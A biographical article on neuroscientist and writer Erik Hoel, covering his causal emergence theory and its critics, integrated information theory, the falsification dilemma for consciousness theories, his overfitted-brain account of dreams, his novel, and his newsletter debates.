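# Erik Hoel: consciousness researcher, novelist and essayist on AI

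## Doctoral work with Giulio Tononi and the theory of causal emergence

Erik Hoel is an American neuroscientist, novelist and essayist. His scientific work concerns consciousness and emergence, the question of how large-scale descriptions of a system relate to the small-scale physics beneath them. He left Tufts University in 2022 to make a living from his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, and now runs a nonprofit institute, Bicameral Labs. Much of his recent writing is about artificial intelligence. He first proposed banning it, and now wants companies to build it so that it cannot be conscious.

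Hoel grew up around books. His mother, Sue Little, opened The Jabberwocky, a bookstore in Newburyport, Massachusetts, in 1972, when she was 23, according to Literary Hub's *The Joy and Privilege of Growing Up in an Indie Bookstore*. Hoel worked there as a teenager, and the Amherst Bulletin reports that new titles often distracted him from his duties. The novelist Andre Dubus III gave him writing lessons when he was 13. Hoel studied creative writing at Hampshire College, graduated in 2010 and meant to become a writer, but he had also spent his last two years there managing a laboratory that recorded brain waves (EEG). His interest in that work led him to start a doctorate in neuroscience at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that autumn.

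### Consciousness and integrated information

Consciousness here means subjective experience, so a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Consciousness researchers try to find out which physical systems have experiences, and why a given brain state goes with one experience rather than another. This is difficult because only the subject can observe the experience. One common method is to hold behaviour steady while experience changes. Hoel did this in his undergraduate thesis using relative blindsight, a laboratory effect in which people perform equally well at a visual task but differ in how aware they are of seeing. He treated the brain as a network and looked at how the balance of local and long-range interactions shifted. In his doctoral dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, Hoel (2016) says he joined the laboratory of the psychiatrist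 Giulio Tononi because of this interest in networks.

Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) starts with properties that he takes every experience to have, the axioms, and infers what a physical system must be like to account for them, the postulates (Tononi, 2015, *Integrated information theory*). One axiom is that every experience is unified. The corresponding postulate is that the parts of its physical basis must constrain one another's past and future states in a way that independent parts could not. Phi measures this integration as the amount of cause-and-effect structure a system loses when it is cut where the cut does least damage. According to IIT, a set of elements whose phi is at a maximum is conscious, regardless of what an outside observer could decode from them. IIT has many critics, and Hoel himself later questioned whether any experiment could falsify it.

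When Hoel arrived in 2010, he and Tononi were the only two people in Madison working on integrated information theory (IIT), according to Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017). Tononi asked him to study how information depends on scale. The question mattered because IIT requires researchers to look for the scale of space and time at which phi is highest, which might be single neurons over milliseconds or columns of neurons over hundreds of milliseconds. Until then, however, the theory had been formalized only for a single, smallest scale. If phi always peaked at that scale, IIT would tie consciousness to the brain's finest-grained mechanisms, which is not where psychologists look for thoughts and decisions.

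Hoel tackled the problem in two steps, first with a simpler measure and then with phi. In a third part of the dissertation, he simulated the visual cortex to investigate why the slow waves of deep sleep weaken during adolescence, and found that reorganised connections between neurons could explain this. He defended the dissertation in January 2016.

### Effective information

The first step became the paper that made Hoel's name. *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) challenged an old argument against emergence. The argument starts from supervenience, the principle that everything about a system's smallest parts (the microscale) determines everything about its larger groupings (the macroscales). If the microscale already settles what happens, macroscale causes add nothing, and including them would count the same causation twice.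 The usual conclusion is that only the microscale causes anything. Hoel and his co-authors accepted supervenience and the rule against counting causes twice, but denied that causation always belongs to the microscale. They said that one has to measure causation at each scale to find out where it belongs.

Their measure, which Tononi had introduced earlier for other purposes, is effective information (EI). Take a system with n possible states that moves in steps. Set it to each state with equal probability, 1/n, and record the probabilities of what follows. Then average those n distributions. EI is the mean divergence of each state's own effects from this average:

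EI = (1/n) · Σ D(effects of state i ‖ average effects)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures, in bits, how much one probability distribution differs from another. Setting the states by hand serves the same purpose as random assignment in a drug trial. It removes the effect of the system's tendency to visit some states more than others, leaving only the "if this, then that" relations between states.

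Two things lower EI. One is noise, when a state could lead to many different successors. Determinism measures its absence, and equals 1 when every state has a single certain successor. The other is convergence, when several states lead to the same successor, so that the effect no longer reveals the cause. Degeneracy measures that. The paper calls determinism minus degeneracy the effectiveness of the system, a number between 0 and 1, and shows that

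EI = effectiveness × log₂(n).

The second factor increases with the number of possible states. A reliable light switch with two positions has an EI of 1 bit, while an equally reliable dimmer with 256 positions, each giving its own brightness, has an EI of 8 bits.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses a system of eight states to show how a macroscale can have more effective information than the microscale. Seven of the states each move to any of those seven with probability 1/7, and the eighth always returns to itself. Averaged over all eight starting points, every state is equally likely to come next, with probability 1/8. Each of the seven departs from this average by log₂(8/7), about 0.19 bits, and the eighth departs from it by log₂(8), or 3 bits. The mean of these eight values is the system's effective information at the microscale. It equals 3 − (7/8)·log₂(7),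 about 0.54 bits out of a possible 3, which gives an effectiveness of 0.18.

We can group the seven wandering states into one macrostate, A, and call the eighth state B. A and B each always lead to themselves. With only two states, the new description can have an EI of at most 1 bit, and it reaches that maximum because it is perfectly deterministic and has no degeneracy. The gain from 0.54 to 1 bit is causal emergence. Grouping always shrinks log₂(n), so it raises EI only when effectiveness rises by more than enough to compensate. As the number of wandering states grows, the microscale's EI falls towards zero while the macroscale's stays at 1 bit.

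The 2013 paper found the same pattern in small networks of logic gates. Grouping four noisy gates into two macro-elements raised EI from 1.15 bits to 1.55, mostly by averaging away the noise. Noise was not essential, since grouping six noiseless gates into three raised EI from 2.43 bits to 3 in a network wired so that many states converged. The largest gain, from 0.59 bits to 3.51, came from grouping nine neuron-like elements in both space and time.

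Grouping states cannot increase EI if the microscale is already deterministic and non-degenerate, meaning that each state has exactly one successor and no two states share one. Effectiveness is then 1 and EI is log₂(n), while any grouping has fewer states and so a lower maximum EI. The basic laws of physics look rather like this, which makes the limit awkward for the theory. The astrobiologist Walker (2016), in *Perspective on Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, welcomed the result but pointed out that its networks rely on feedback and irreversible logic, whereas physics describes its lowest level with reversible laws. She left open whether causal emergence survives if one starts from that level. Hoel also calls this an open question. He adds a more modest and safer claim than the one against reductionism, which is that the method would still help scientists choose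 a scale wherever the lowest level they can reach is noisy.

### From EI to phi, and to Shannon's channels

The second step returned to IIT. EI treats a system as a whole, whereas phi also depends on whether the whole is more than its parts, and counts the causal roles of every subset. Hoel, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, computed phi for small simulated systems at every scale and found that it too can peak at a macroscale, in space, time or both. This gave IIT a needed proof in principle that the theory does not have to place consciousness in the smallest parts. The simulations did not establish where phi peaks in a real brain. Albantakis told Quanta Magazine that her guess was columns of around 100 neurons. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, looked for a macroscale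 peak over time in fruit fly brains, with mixed results. *Intrinsic units* (2026) reproduces the 2016 finding in the current version of IIT.

Hoel, by then at Columbia University, used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to give a deeper reason why grouping should help. A noisy channel turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, and the information that gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's capacity is the most information that can get through. Hoel's 2017 paper in *Entropy*, "When the Map Is Better Than the Territory", treats a system as a channel, with interventions as inputs and effects as outputs. A macroscale is then a code. Someone who sends messages through the eight-state system using all eight states will make constant errors, because seven of the inputs are indistinguishable at the other end. Using only "A" and "B" leaves the sender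 fewer symbols to choose from but eliminates the errors.

The comparison makes the arithmetic easier to understand and shows that the two scales differ in the choice of inputs. Critics focused on that choice.

### The objection about interventions

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had told *Quanta* that even the most orthodox reductionist could accept most of what Hoel was saying. In June 2017 he read the mathematics and wrote a longer reply, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. It uses a variant in which the first seven states all go to state 1. The losses now come from convergence instead of noise, but EI is again 0.54 bits and grouping again raises it to 1 bit. Aaronson calls the gain "a normalization issue". The two EI figures come from different experiments, since testing the eight microstates equally means testing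 macrostate A seven times as often as B, while testing A and B equally means testing the eighth microstate far more often than any other.

The eight-state example with the random wanderers shows how much this choice matters. The table gives the amount of information that passes from cause to effect under each choice, and that amount as a fraction of the maximum for that number of states.

| Description | How often each state is set | Information | Maximum | Ratio |
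|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight microstates | 1/8 each | 0.54 bits | 3 bits | 0.18 |
| Two macrostates | 1/2 each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.00 |
| Two macrostates | A 7/8, B 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 1 bit | 0.54 |
| Eight microstates | seven at 1/14 each, the eighth 1/2 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.33 |

With matching interventions, the two scales have the same EI, either 0.54 bits or 1 bit. In general, when the interventions match, the macroscale's EI can equal the microscale's but never exceed it, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate. Hoel and his co-authors were open about this in the 2013 paper, where they wrote that giving the macrostates equal weight changes the weights of the microstates, and that this lets the macroscale's EI exceed the microscale's.

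Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, make a related point using the theory of causal models. To "set the system to A" is ambiguous because seven different microstates count as A. This is harmless in the example, where all seven behave alike. But when microstates in the same group have different effects, the effect of "setting A" depends on which one the experimenter picked, and the equal weighting in Hoel's method hides the difference. They also show that the result of dropping variables and grouping states depends on which is done first. They argue that a sound method for moving between scales should avoid both problems.

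Hoel answered Aaronson at length in his newsletter. *A primer on causal emergence* (Hoel, 2021) argues that matching interventions is the unfair choice. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter flips it up half the time and down half the time. Aaronson's rule would require weighting "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that make up each, so the strength of the switch would depend on facts unrelated to switches. This correctly describes how people run experiments, and it is a good reason to use even weights when studying macroscale causes on their own terms. It is weaker support for the claim that the additional half bit belongs to the system. The microscale yields the same full bit when tested with the same interventions, so the macroscale's advantage comes from weighting interventions evenly at each scale, not from anything the microscale lacks.

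In the same essay, Hoel describes a criticism he thinks is stronger: nobody had shown that EI is the uniquely right measure of causation, and a better measure might show no emergence at all.

### Other measures, and Causal Emergence 2.0

*Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) addressed that criticism by testing over a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Every measure showed causal emergence in some cases, under several ways of choosing the interventions, and EI was the most conservative. The measures agree because they all combine sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, P(e|c), and necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent and the other possible causes remain. Determinism and degeneracy are their counterparts in information theory, and grouping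 can improve both.

So the result does not depend on a quirk of EI. But the dozen measures share ingredients, so they are not independent evidence, and any flaw in comparing sufficiency across scales would affect all of them.

Hoel (2025) then rebuilt the theory on determinism and degeneracy in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. He concedes that a theory of emergence should not depend on the assumptions behind EI, and drops the size factor, log₂(n). This leaves determinism plus "specificity" (1 minus degeneracy), minus 1, which is the old effectiveness under a new name. Without the size factor, the theory finds emergence where the old one found none. For example, suppose eight states are split into two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. EI is 1 bit both before and after grouping, so there is no gain under the 2013 theory, but effectiveness rises from one third to 1.

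Hoel says that the new version no longer needs uniform interventions to detect emergence, and the table supports this. With Aaronson's weights, the information is 0.54 bits at both scales, but the ratio rises from 0.18 at the microscale to 0.54 at the macroscale, entirely because the information is divided by 3 bits at the microscale and by 1 bit at the macroscale. Whether this answers Aaronson depends on whether a measure of causation should capture how much a cause reveals about the future or how reliably causes and effects correspond, given the alternatives at that scale. The macroscale still never does better on the first, but it can on the second, and in this example it does so without a special choice of weights. Hoel means the second, which is why he separates causation from prediction. The position of every particle in a room would predict a thermostat's reading, but the temperature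 is necessary for that reading and no particular arrangement of particles is, since countless others would give the same one.

The other large change is that more than one scale can now do causal work. The 2013 theory held that only the scale with the highest EI did any, so the microscale did none if a macroscale had higher EI. Hoel now finds that conclusion hard to defend. In the new version, he starts at the microscale, merges states step by step, and credits each step with whatever it adds to the score. The microscale keeps its own share. He also measures how widely the gains are spread along this path, which he calls emergent complexity. It is low if one scale supplies nearly all the gains and high if many contribute. Hoel compares two eight-state systems that end in the same pair of macrostates. The one with no structure in between scores 1.67 bits, and the one with an intermediate layer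 scores 2.07. The journal *Patterns* published the theory in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026).

A single path leaves out most of the ways to group a system's states. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. *Engineering Emergence* (2025), which Hoel wrote with the Amsterdam researcher Abel Jansma, covers every grouping. Jansma and Hoel score each one and keep only those that score higher than every finer grouping beneath them. In a system of five states, with one source, a cycle of two and two end points, they keep five of the 52 groupings, and the one that separates source, cycle and end points adds the most. They call the groupings they keep the emergent hierarchy, which can be "top-heavy", "bottom-heavy" or spread across the middle.

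Jansma and Hoel also use the method in reverse, to design systems to specification. By arranging states in noisy cycles, they build small systems in which only one macroscale out of 877 possible groupings contributes anything. They also find that in networks that grow by attaching new nodes to well-connected old ones, emergent complexity peaks near the attachment strength that produces "scale-free" networks.

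*Causal Emergence 2.0* discarded groupings whose dynamics did not match those of the microscale, which partly addressed Eberhardt and Lee's worry about ambiguous interventions. Jansma and Hoel drop this check, which may reopen the worry. They say the check made no significant difference to their results, but do not show the data.

They suggest using the method in the design of brain implants that connect people to AI systems. They argue that a person stays in control only if the scale of human psychology keeps contributing to what the combined system does, and that engineers may have to design for this. Such a use is a long way off, because the method assumes that every transition probability is known in advance, and the largest networks in the paper have only 40 states.

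## Research at Columbia and Tufts: brains, dreams and how to test a theory of consciousness

After his doctorate, Hoel became a postdoctoral researcher in Rafael Yuste's neurotechnology laboratory at Columbia University. According to *Erik Hoel*, a Big Questions Online profile from that period, he also made periodic visits to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He was still at Columbia in July 2018. By July 2020, when he posted *The Overfitted Brain*, a preprint of his theory of dreams, he had moved to Tufts University. He was a research assistant professor at its Allen Discovery Center, which the biologist Michael Levin directs, until he resigned in November 2022.

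### Local brain activity under anaesthesia

Anaesthesia lets consciousness researchers turn experience off and on again. Earlier work had linked it to a breakdown in communication between distant brain areas. On one popular view, each small patch of cortex carries on much as it does in a waking brain but is cut off from the rest. Wenzel, Han and colleagues (2018), a team of seven that included Yuste and Hoel, tested this view in *Reduced repertoire of cortical microstates and neuronal ensembles*, published in *Cell Systems* in 2019.

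They recorded small patches of cortex in mice at different depths of anaesthesia, using electrodes and calcium imaging, which makes neurons glow when they fire. They also analysed recordings from grids of tiny electrodes in people. One analysis mapped each moment of activity, placing similar patterns close together so that distinct states of the network appeared as separate clusters. Another measured how repetitive the activity was by how much a compression algorithm could shrink each recording.

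Under anaesthesia the networks had fewer distinguishable states, and fewer groups of neurons acted independently of one another. The drop in overall firing did not fully explain this. Michael Wenzel, the lead author, suggested in Medical Xpress' *Researchers examine how our brain generates consciousness—and loses it* (2019) that the local disruption might cause the long-range breakdown.

That order of events is a conjecture, and the local changes may be due more to the drugs than to unconsciousness itself. Boyce, Dard and Cossart, in *Cortical neuronal assemblies coordinate with EEG microstate dynamics during resting wakefulness*, found no difference in the structure of such groups between quiet wakefulness and natural sleep in mice. People often dream in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, so the REM result proves little. But if losing consciousness always reduced the number of independent groups,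 the study should have found some reduction in non-REM sleep, when dreams are rarer.

### Protein networks and the "certainty paradox"

At Tufts, Hoel applied the mathematics of causal emergence to cell biology with collaborators including Levin and Brennan Klein, a network scientist at Northeastern University. Klein, Hoel and colleagues (2021) studied interactomes, which are maps of the interactions between a cell's proteins, in *Evolution and emergence*. They took maps for 1,840 species from a public database: 1,539 bacteria, 111 archaea (single-celled organisms that, like bacteria, have no cell nucleus) and 190 eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus. Together, the maps contained almost 8.8 million interactions.

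To apply effective information (EI) to a map, they imagined a walker who steps at random from each protein to one of its partners, with the proteins taking the place of a system's states. The walker's next step has 1 bit of uncertainty from a protein with two partners and 3 bits from a protein with eight. Effectiveness is again EI divided by log₂(n), where n is the number of proteins.

Bacteria had a mean effectiveness of 0.77 and eukaryotes 0.72, a small difference but very unlikely to be due to chance. These figures cover only the best-studied species, which included too few archaea to analyze. The difference held when the team added all the other species. *Emergence* (2025), a review, mistakenly describes the study as a comparison of multicellular with single-celled organisms, but many eukaryotes, such as yeast, are single-celled.

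Klein and colleagues then looked for clusters of proteins that raised the network's EI when merged into single nodes. Merging raised EI more in eukaryotes than in bacteria. The team's proposed explanation starts from what it calls the "certainty paradox". A network in which each protein has one precise target is reliable, but losing a single protein can break it. Redundant connections protect against such losses but make the outcome of any one interaction less certain. A network could have both advantages if it were noisy at the microscale and reliable at the macroscale. To support this explanation, the team deleted proteins at random, 1 per cent at a time, and measured how quickly the network fell apart. Proteins inside the merged clusters had an average resilience score of 0.54, against 0.33 for those outside.

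The clusters are unlikely to be an accident of the method, because randomised networks in which every protein kept its number of partners showed at most 3 per cent of the original causal emergence. The "noise" is harder to interpret. Nobody measured how often these proteins bind to one another, so the team treated every recorded partner as equally likely, and a protein counts as noisy because it has many partners. Biologists may have catalogued more partners for some species than for others, and randomising the links cannot correct for that, since each protein keeps the same number of partners. The resilience result is also less independent than it looks, because extra connections tend both to lower effectiveness and to hold a network together. The gain from merging nodes still depends on weighting the nodes evenly at each scale, which Aaronson objected to.

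### The Kleiner–Hoel dilemma

Like most experiments in the field, the anaesthesia study needed both recordings of the brain and some outward sign of whether the subject was conscious. In *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021), Hoel and Johannes Kleiner of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy examined what follows from relying on both.

A theory such as integrated information theory (IIT) takes data about the inside of a system, from a brain scan for instance, and predicts what the system is experiencing. The experimenter cannot observe the experience to check the prediction, and has to infer it from other data, usually what the subject says or does. Call all the data from one trial o. Then pred(o) is the set of experiences that the theory allows, and inf(o) is the experience that the experimenter infers. The two conflict when

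inf(o) ∉ pred(o),

that is, when the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones. If the experimenter's inference is right, the theory is false.

Adrien Doerig and colleagues had already used the gap between the two kinds of data against IIT. Their 2019 "unfolding argument" concerns two types of neural network. In a recurrent network, signals loop back to units they have already passed through. In a feedforward network, signals travel in one direction only, and IIT assigns such a network a phi of zero, which means it isn't conscious. But an engineer can turn a recurrent network into a feedforward one by copying it for every time step and running each connection forward to the next copy. The unfolded network is much larger but gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If the original reports seeing a red square, so does the unfolded version. Under IIT, only the original can be conscious,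 but no report or behaviour could confirm this. Doerig and colleagues concluded that IIT is either false or outside science.

Kleiner and Hoel saw that the argument does not depend on loops or on phi. They define a substitution as any exchange of one system for another that leaves the reports the same but completely changes the theory's prediction. Suppose a theory predicts that system A sees a cat and system B sees nothing, but both report a cat. The experimenter infers the same experience from both reports, and that experience cannot match both predictions. So the theory is wrong about at least one system, unless the inference is wrong.

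One such case would not be a serious problem, since an experimenter may sometimes misjudge what a system experiences. But a substitution exists for every possible report, given two modest assumptions. Some of the theory's predictions must exclude one another, and it must be possible to change a system's internal workings without changing its reports. Artificial neural networks meet the second assumption, because an engineer can rearrange their hidden units and keep the output the same. So does a general-purpose computer, if it can imitate a brain's responses. So either every inference from reports is mistaken or the theory is already false. Even if a theory passed every test run on human brains, some other system would still refute it.

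A theory can avoid the substitution problem by tying its predictions to reports. If it holds that a system is conscious of whatever it can report, a substitution that preserves the reports also preserves the prediction. But then the prediction can't disagree with what experimenters infer from the reports in any real or imaginable experiment, so experiments can't tell us whether the theory is true. Such a theory is trivial because it only restates behaviour. Kleiner and Hoel put behaviourism in this category and, more tentatively, global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when it is available across the whole brain. Global workspace theory is trivial if it is about what a subject can report, but substitutions threaten it if it is about a particular surge of neural activity.

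Most sciences avoid the dilemma because they can separately measure the things they relate. A physicist testing a theory of how temperature depends on molecular motion can measure the motion with one instrument and the temperature with another. In consciousness research, the same physical system produces both the brain data and the reports, and nothing measures the experience itself.

The philosopher Niccolò Negro defended IIT against the unfolding argument in 2020, arguing that IIT starts from the structure of experience rather than from what outsiders observe. Kleiner and Hoel answer that this argument would remove the need for tests only if experience led to exactly one theory. Critics of IIT have argued that its axioms do not determine its postulates, and nobody knows what the experiences of non-human systems are like.

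Another objection is that researchers should trust reports only from humans. Kleiner and Hoel reply that animal behaviour would then not count as evidence, and that stimulating a human brain might produce substitutions inside it anyway. The first reply works only against the strictest version of the objection, because a researcher can give more weight to reports from brainlike systems and still learn something from an octopus. People believe a patient who describes pain partly because the patient has a brain like theirs, and few would extend the same trust to a giant table of prewritten answers. A researcher who weighs reports this way relies partly on a system's internal workings, so swapping those workings could change the inference as well as the prediction.

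This resembles "lenient dependency", one of two ways out that Kleiner and Hoel suggest, in which predictions and inferences would be linked, but loosely enough that they could still disagree. They knew of no theory or test with this property. The other way out is a theory in which experiences change what happens physically in ways that the physical facts alone would not predict. An experimenter could look for such changes directly, but most neuroscientists would find the idea hard to accept.

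### Dreams and the overfitted brain

Kleiner and Hoel drew their clearest substitutions from artificial neural networks. In a second paper from the same spring, *The overfitted brain* (Hoel, 2021), Hoel used these networks to explain why animals dream. The paper starts from overfitting, a common failure in machine learning. Engineers train a network on a set of examples and check it on examples it has not seen. At first it improves on both. If training goes on too long, or if the training examples are too alike, it keeps improving on the training set while its results on new examples stall or get worse. For example, a network that has seen dogs only on grass may have learned to recognise grass rather than dogs.

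Hoel argues that brains run the same risk because one day in an animal's life is much like the next. He also pointed out in Medical Xpress (2021) that engineers can switch off learning once a network is good enough, whereas a brain never stops learning. In his overfitted brain hypothesis, he proposes that dreams counteract the problem by giving the brain strange experiences to learn from. In his account, random activity in the higher levels of the cortex travels down to the sensory areas and produces input that resembles the world without copying any particular day.

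He compares three features of dreams with three techniques for training neural networks. Dreams are sparse, with so little detail that people can rarely read or use a phone in them. In "dropout", engineers delete parts of the input at random, which stops a network from relying on any single detail. Dreams are also hallucinatory, with one person turning into another, or a house into a spaceship. In "domain randomisation", engineers distort the training data. Researchers needed this technique to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Dreams also take the form of stories. Hoel likens this to training on examples that another network has generated, and suggests that the brain invents stories because people understand events through stories. An animal that deleted or distorted its input while awake would soon come to harm, so the brain does this during sleep.

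The hypothesis fits what people dream about. In the research Hoel reviews, fewer than 2 per cent of dream reports relate to memories of specific events. A study of 880 dreams, half of them from after the attacks of 11 September 2001, found none in which planes hit tall buildings, although all the dreamers had watched the attacks repeatedly on television. The surest way to make people dream about something is to have them do a new task over and over. People who play Tetris for hours dream of altered versions of the game, and so do patients with amnesia. If dreams existed to replay memories, the television pictures should have appeared in them. The Tetris dreams are what one would expect if dreams exist to help the brain generalise from what it has practised too narrowly.

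The evidence that dreaming improves performance is weaker. Hoel cites a study in which people who practised telling textures apart for too long got worse at it, and recovered after sleep but not after the same time awake. He also cites a finding that sleep helps adults little on perceptual tasks and much more on cognitive ones, because, he suggests, adult perception is already well trained. The two findings seem to conflict, since telling textures apart is a perceptual task, though the excessive practice might explain the exception. A larger problem is that nearly all of this research compares sleep with wakefulness, and a benefit of sleep need not come from dreams. Hoel himself attributes other functions to dreamless sleep, such as flushing waste from the brain. He concedes that there is no strong evidence yet that dream content changes connections between neurons in the way waking experience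 does.

He proposes several tests. Losing sleep, and dreams in particular, should damage the ability to generalise more than the ability to memorise, and experimenters could check this in mice by seeing how far a learned fear spreads to similar situations. Modellers could give realistic artificial networks alternating phases of real and dreamlike input and see whether they overfit less. The most practical idea is a "dream substitution", which is unrelated to the substitutions in his paper with Kleiner. Hoel suggested in Technology Networks' *The Weirdness of Our Dreams Could Explain Their Function, Suggests New Theory* that researchers show sleep-deprived volunteers strange scenes in virtual reality for 20 minutes. If this reversed some of the effects of lost sleep, dreams might have a similar benefit. The experiment would need a comparison group shown equally exciting but ordinary scenes,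 because any novelty can make a tired person more alert.

Many researchers instead link dreams to the storage of memories, and others to emotional health. *Evidence for an emotional adaptive function of dreams* discusses simulation theories, in which dreams are credible imitations of real life that prepare people for similar situations when awake. Hoel objects that few dreams contain threats and that dreamers seldom respond to them realistically.

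The closest rival is predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its own input and tries to reduce its errors. *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, an earlier paper in that tradition, had already suggested that dreams need varied content because the brain would otherwise overfit its model of the world. Hoel made this idea the centre of a theory, dropped the assumption that the brain's main goal is to reduce prediction errors, and credited the strangeness of dreams with preventing overfitting. He argues that if dreaming served to reduce errors, dreams should become less surprising with age, but children's dreams are plainer than adults'. This counts against the idea that dreams make the brain's model more consistent with itself, but much less against the earlier paper's point about variety.

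Later researchers have treated the hypothesis as one of several candidates. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* sets it beside Francis Crick's proposal that "we dream to forget", in which the brain weakens unwanted connections during REM sleep. In Hoel's version, the brain generalises by learning from distorted input and does not need to erase particular memories. *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* argues that theories like his overlook a more basic possible function of dreams, helping the cortex form meaningful categories in the first place.

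Hoel had already applied the idea to art in "Enter the Supersensorium", a 2019 essay in *The Baffler* subtitled "the neuroscientific case for art in the age of Netflix", which he cites in the dream paper. At the end of the paper, he suggests that novels and films may work as artificial dreams and protect people from overfitting to their own lives. This would give people a reason to spend so much time on stories they know to be false, which evolutionary psychologists have struggled to explain. Some have compared the arts to cheesecake, which is pleasant but of no benefit.

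## The two books, the newsletter and the first essays on AI, 2021 to early 2025

### *The Revelations*

The Overlook Press published Hoel's novel *The Revelations* in April 2021, the same spring as his dream paper. Its hero, Kierk Suren, was once a rising star of neuroscience, but his search for a theory of consciousness has left him homeless and scribbling in a notebook. A fellowship at New York University gives him a second chance, and he joins a group of eight young consciousness researchers. One of them then dies, in what might be an accident or a murder. According to Abrams Books' page for the novel, Suren neglects his own work to investigate the death, which brings him closer to another researcher, Carmen Green.

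Much of the setting comes from Hoel's life. He told Tufts Now (2021) that he likes to write about places he knows because his subjects are complex and he needs to get the small details of experiments and academic life right. Suren has dropped out of a doctorate in Wisconsin, where Hoel finished his, and both go on to New York. The fellowship is named after Francis Crick, who helped make consciousness a respectable subject again in the late twentieth century. The novel describes experiments on primates. In *THE REVELATIONS*, a page on his website, Hoel calls the book, among other things, an exposé of academia and scientific careerism.

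Abrams Books quotes *Publishers Weekly*, which called the novel a "dizzying, impressive debut", and CrimeReads, which thought it one of the most ambitious of the year. Publishers choose the most favorable lines, so these quotations are a poor guide to what critics in general thought. The Center for Fiction longlisted the novel for its First Novel Prize. Hoel says the Italian translation drew far more attention than the American edition.

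### The newsletter and its first successes

Hoel began publishing The Intrinsic Perspective regularly in 2021. Two of its early successes were unrelated to AI and had little to do with consciousness.

In March 2022 he published *Why we stopped making Einsteins*. He wrote that the internet had given most of the world almost free access to knowledge, but no golden age had followed. He also cited data showing a long decline in the number of acclaimed scientists and artists relative to the number of people with the education to become one. The data end in 1950, so they cannot show the internet's effect. He attributed the lack of geniuses to the loss of what he calls aristocratic tutoring, in which an expert adult spent long hours alone with a child, discussing ideas instead of preparing for tests. For example, Bertrand Russell had a string of tutors and did not go to school until he was 16. John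 Stuart Mill's father started teaching him Greek at three. A family tutor named Max Talmud introduced Einstein to geometry at 12. Hoel also cited Benjamin Bloom, an education researcher who found in the 1980s that the average tutored student did better than 98 per cent of an ordinary class.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagreed in *Contra Hoel On Aristocratic Tutoring*. He argued that if tutoring produced half of past geniuses, losing it could at most halve their number, and he doubted the share was that high. He named six geniuses who seemed not to have had such tutors. Hoel discussed each of the six in *Objections to the importance of aristocratic tutoring*.

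| Genius | Alexander | Hoel |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | Local school at 12, Cambridge at 17 | Perhaps taught at home first, and had a tutor at Cambridge |
| Mozart | Taught by his father, as many musicians still are | Taught by his father, which counts |
| Darwin | At school from the age of 8 | Governesses at home, and hired tutors later |
| Pasteur | School at 8, college at 16 | Not tutored, unless his college's methods count |
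| Dickens | Learned mostly by reading novels | Taught to read and love books by his mother |
| Edison | Taught by his mother, then read on his own | Taught by his mother, a former schoolteacher, which counts |

Hoel made a mistake about Darwin. The governesses in the passage he quotes, Miss Thorley and Miss Ludwig, taught Darwin's children rather than Darwin himself. Otherwise Hoel and Alexander mostly agree on the facts and differ over what counts as tutoring. Alexander replied in the comments that if lessons from a parent count, then millions of home-schooled children have aristocratic tutors today, and so does everyone at Oxford and Cambridge. This is a serious problem for Hoel, because a narrow definition leaves out too many past geniuses, while a broad one includes so many living people that tutoring can hardly have disappeared.

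Alexander's own explanation is that good ideas have become harder to find and that progress is now spread over far more researchers. Hoel accepts some of this and says he never claimed tutoring was the only cause. But he points out that the explanation fits science better than novels or music, where there is no obvious stock of ideas to run out. He also notes that chess players still have personal coaches and keep getting better, though they now also train with computers. Neither man has the comparison that would settle the matter. Rich families tutored many children who never became geniuses, so a list of tutored geniuses cannot show how much the tutoring added.

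Later that year Hoel entered Alexander's annual book review contest with "The Gossip Trap", a review of *The Dawn of Everything* by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow. Readers voted on the anonymous entries. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review Contest 2022 Winners* (2022) put Hoel first of 141 entrants, with a prize of $5,000. Alexander was glad the entries were anonymous, because otherwise he would have wondered whether Hoel, the best-known entrant, had won because his fans voted for him.

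Graeber and Wengrow argue that prehistoric people chose their forms of government as consciously as we do, and that some societies had rulers for only one season of the year. In his entry as first published in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Hoel finds much of this convincing but says they overstate their case and dismiss what the archaeologist Colin Renfrew called the sapient paradox. People much like us have existed for 100,000 to 200,000 years, yet monuments, farming and trade networks are only about 12,000 years old. Hoel attributes this delay to gossip. In a group of about 150, everyone knows everyone else, and reputation takes the place of laws and officials. He thinks this kept people in line but held the species back, and that civilisation began when formal institutions gave people some protection from gossip. He fears that social media is now bringing back this control by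 gossip. The theory is ingenious but hard to test, because gossip leaves no archaeological evidence.

### Leaving Tufts

The contest helped persuade Hoel that his readers were online. In September 2022, *A contest won, exoplanets discovered, publishing in perspective* (Hoel, 2022) cited sales figures in which 65 per cent of new books from big publishers sold fewer than 1,000 copies in a year. Hoel calculated that his median newsletter post got more reads than 95 per cent of such books. He admitted that a page view is not a sale, and that neither proves anybody read the text. Still, he saw little reason not to put most of his future writing into the newsletter.

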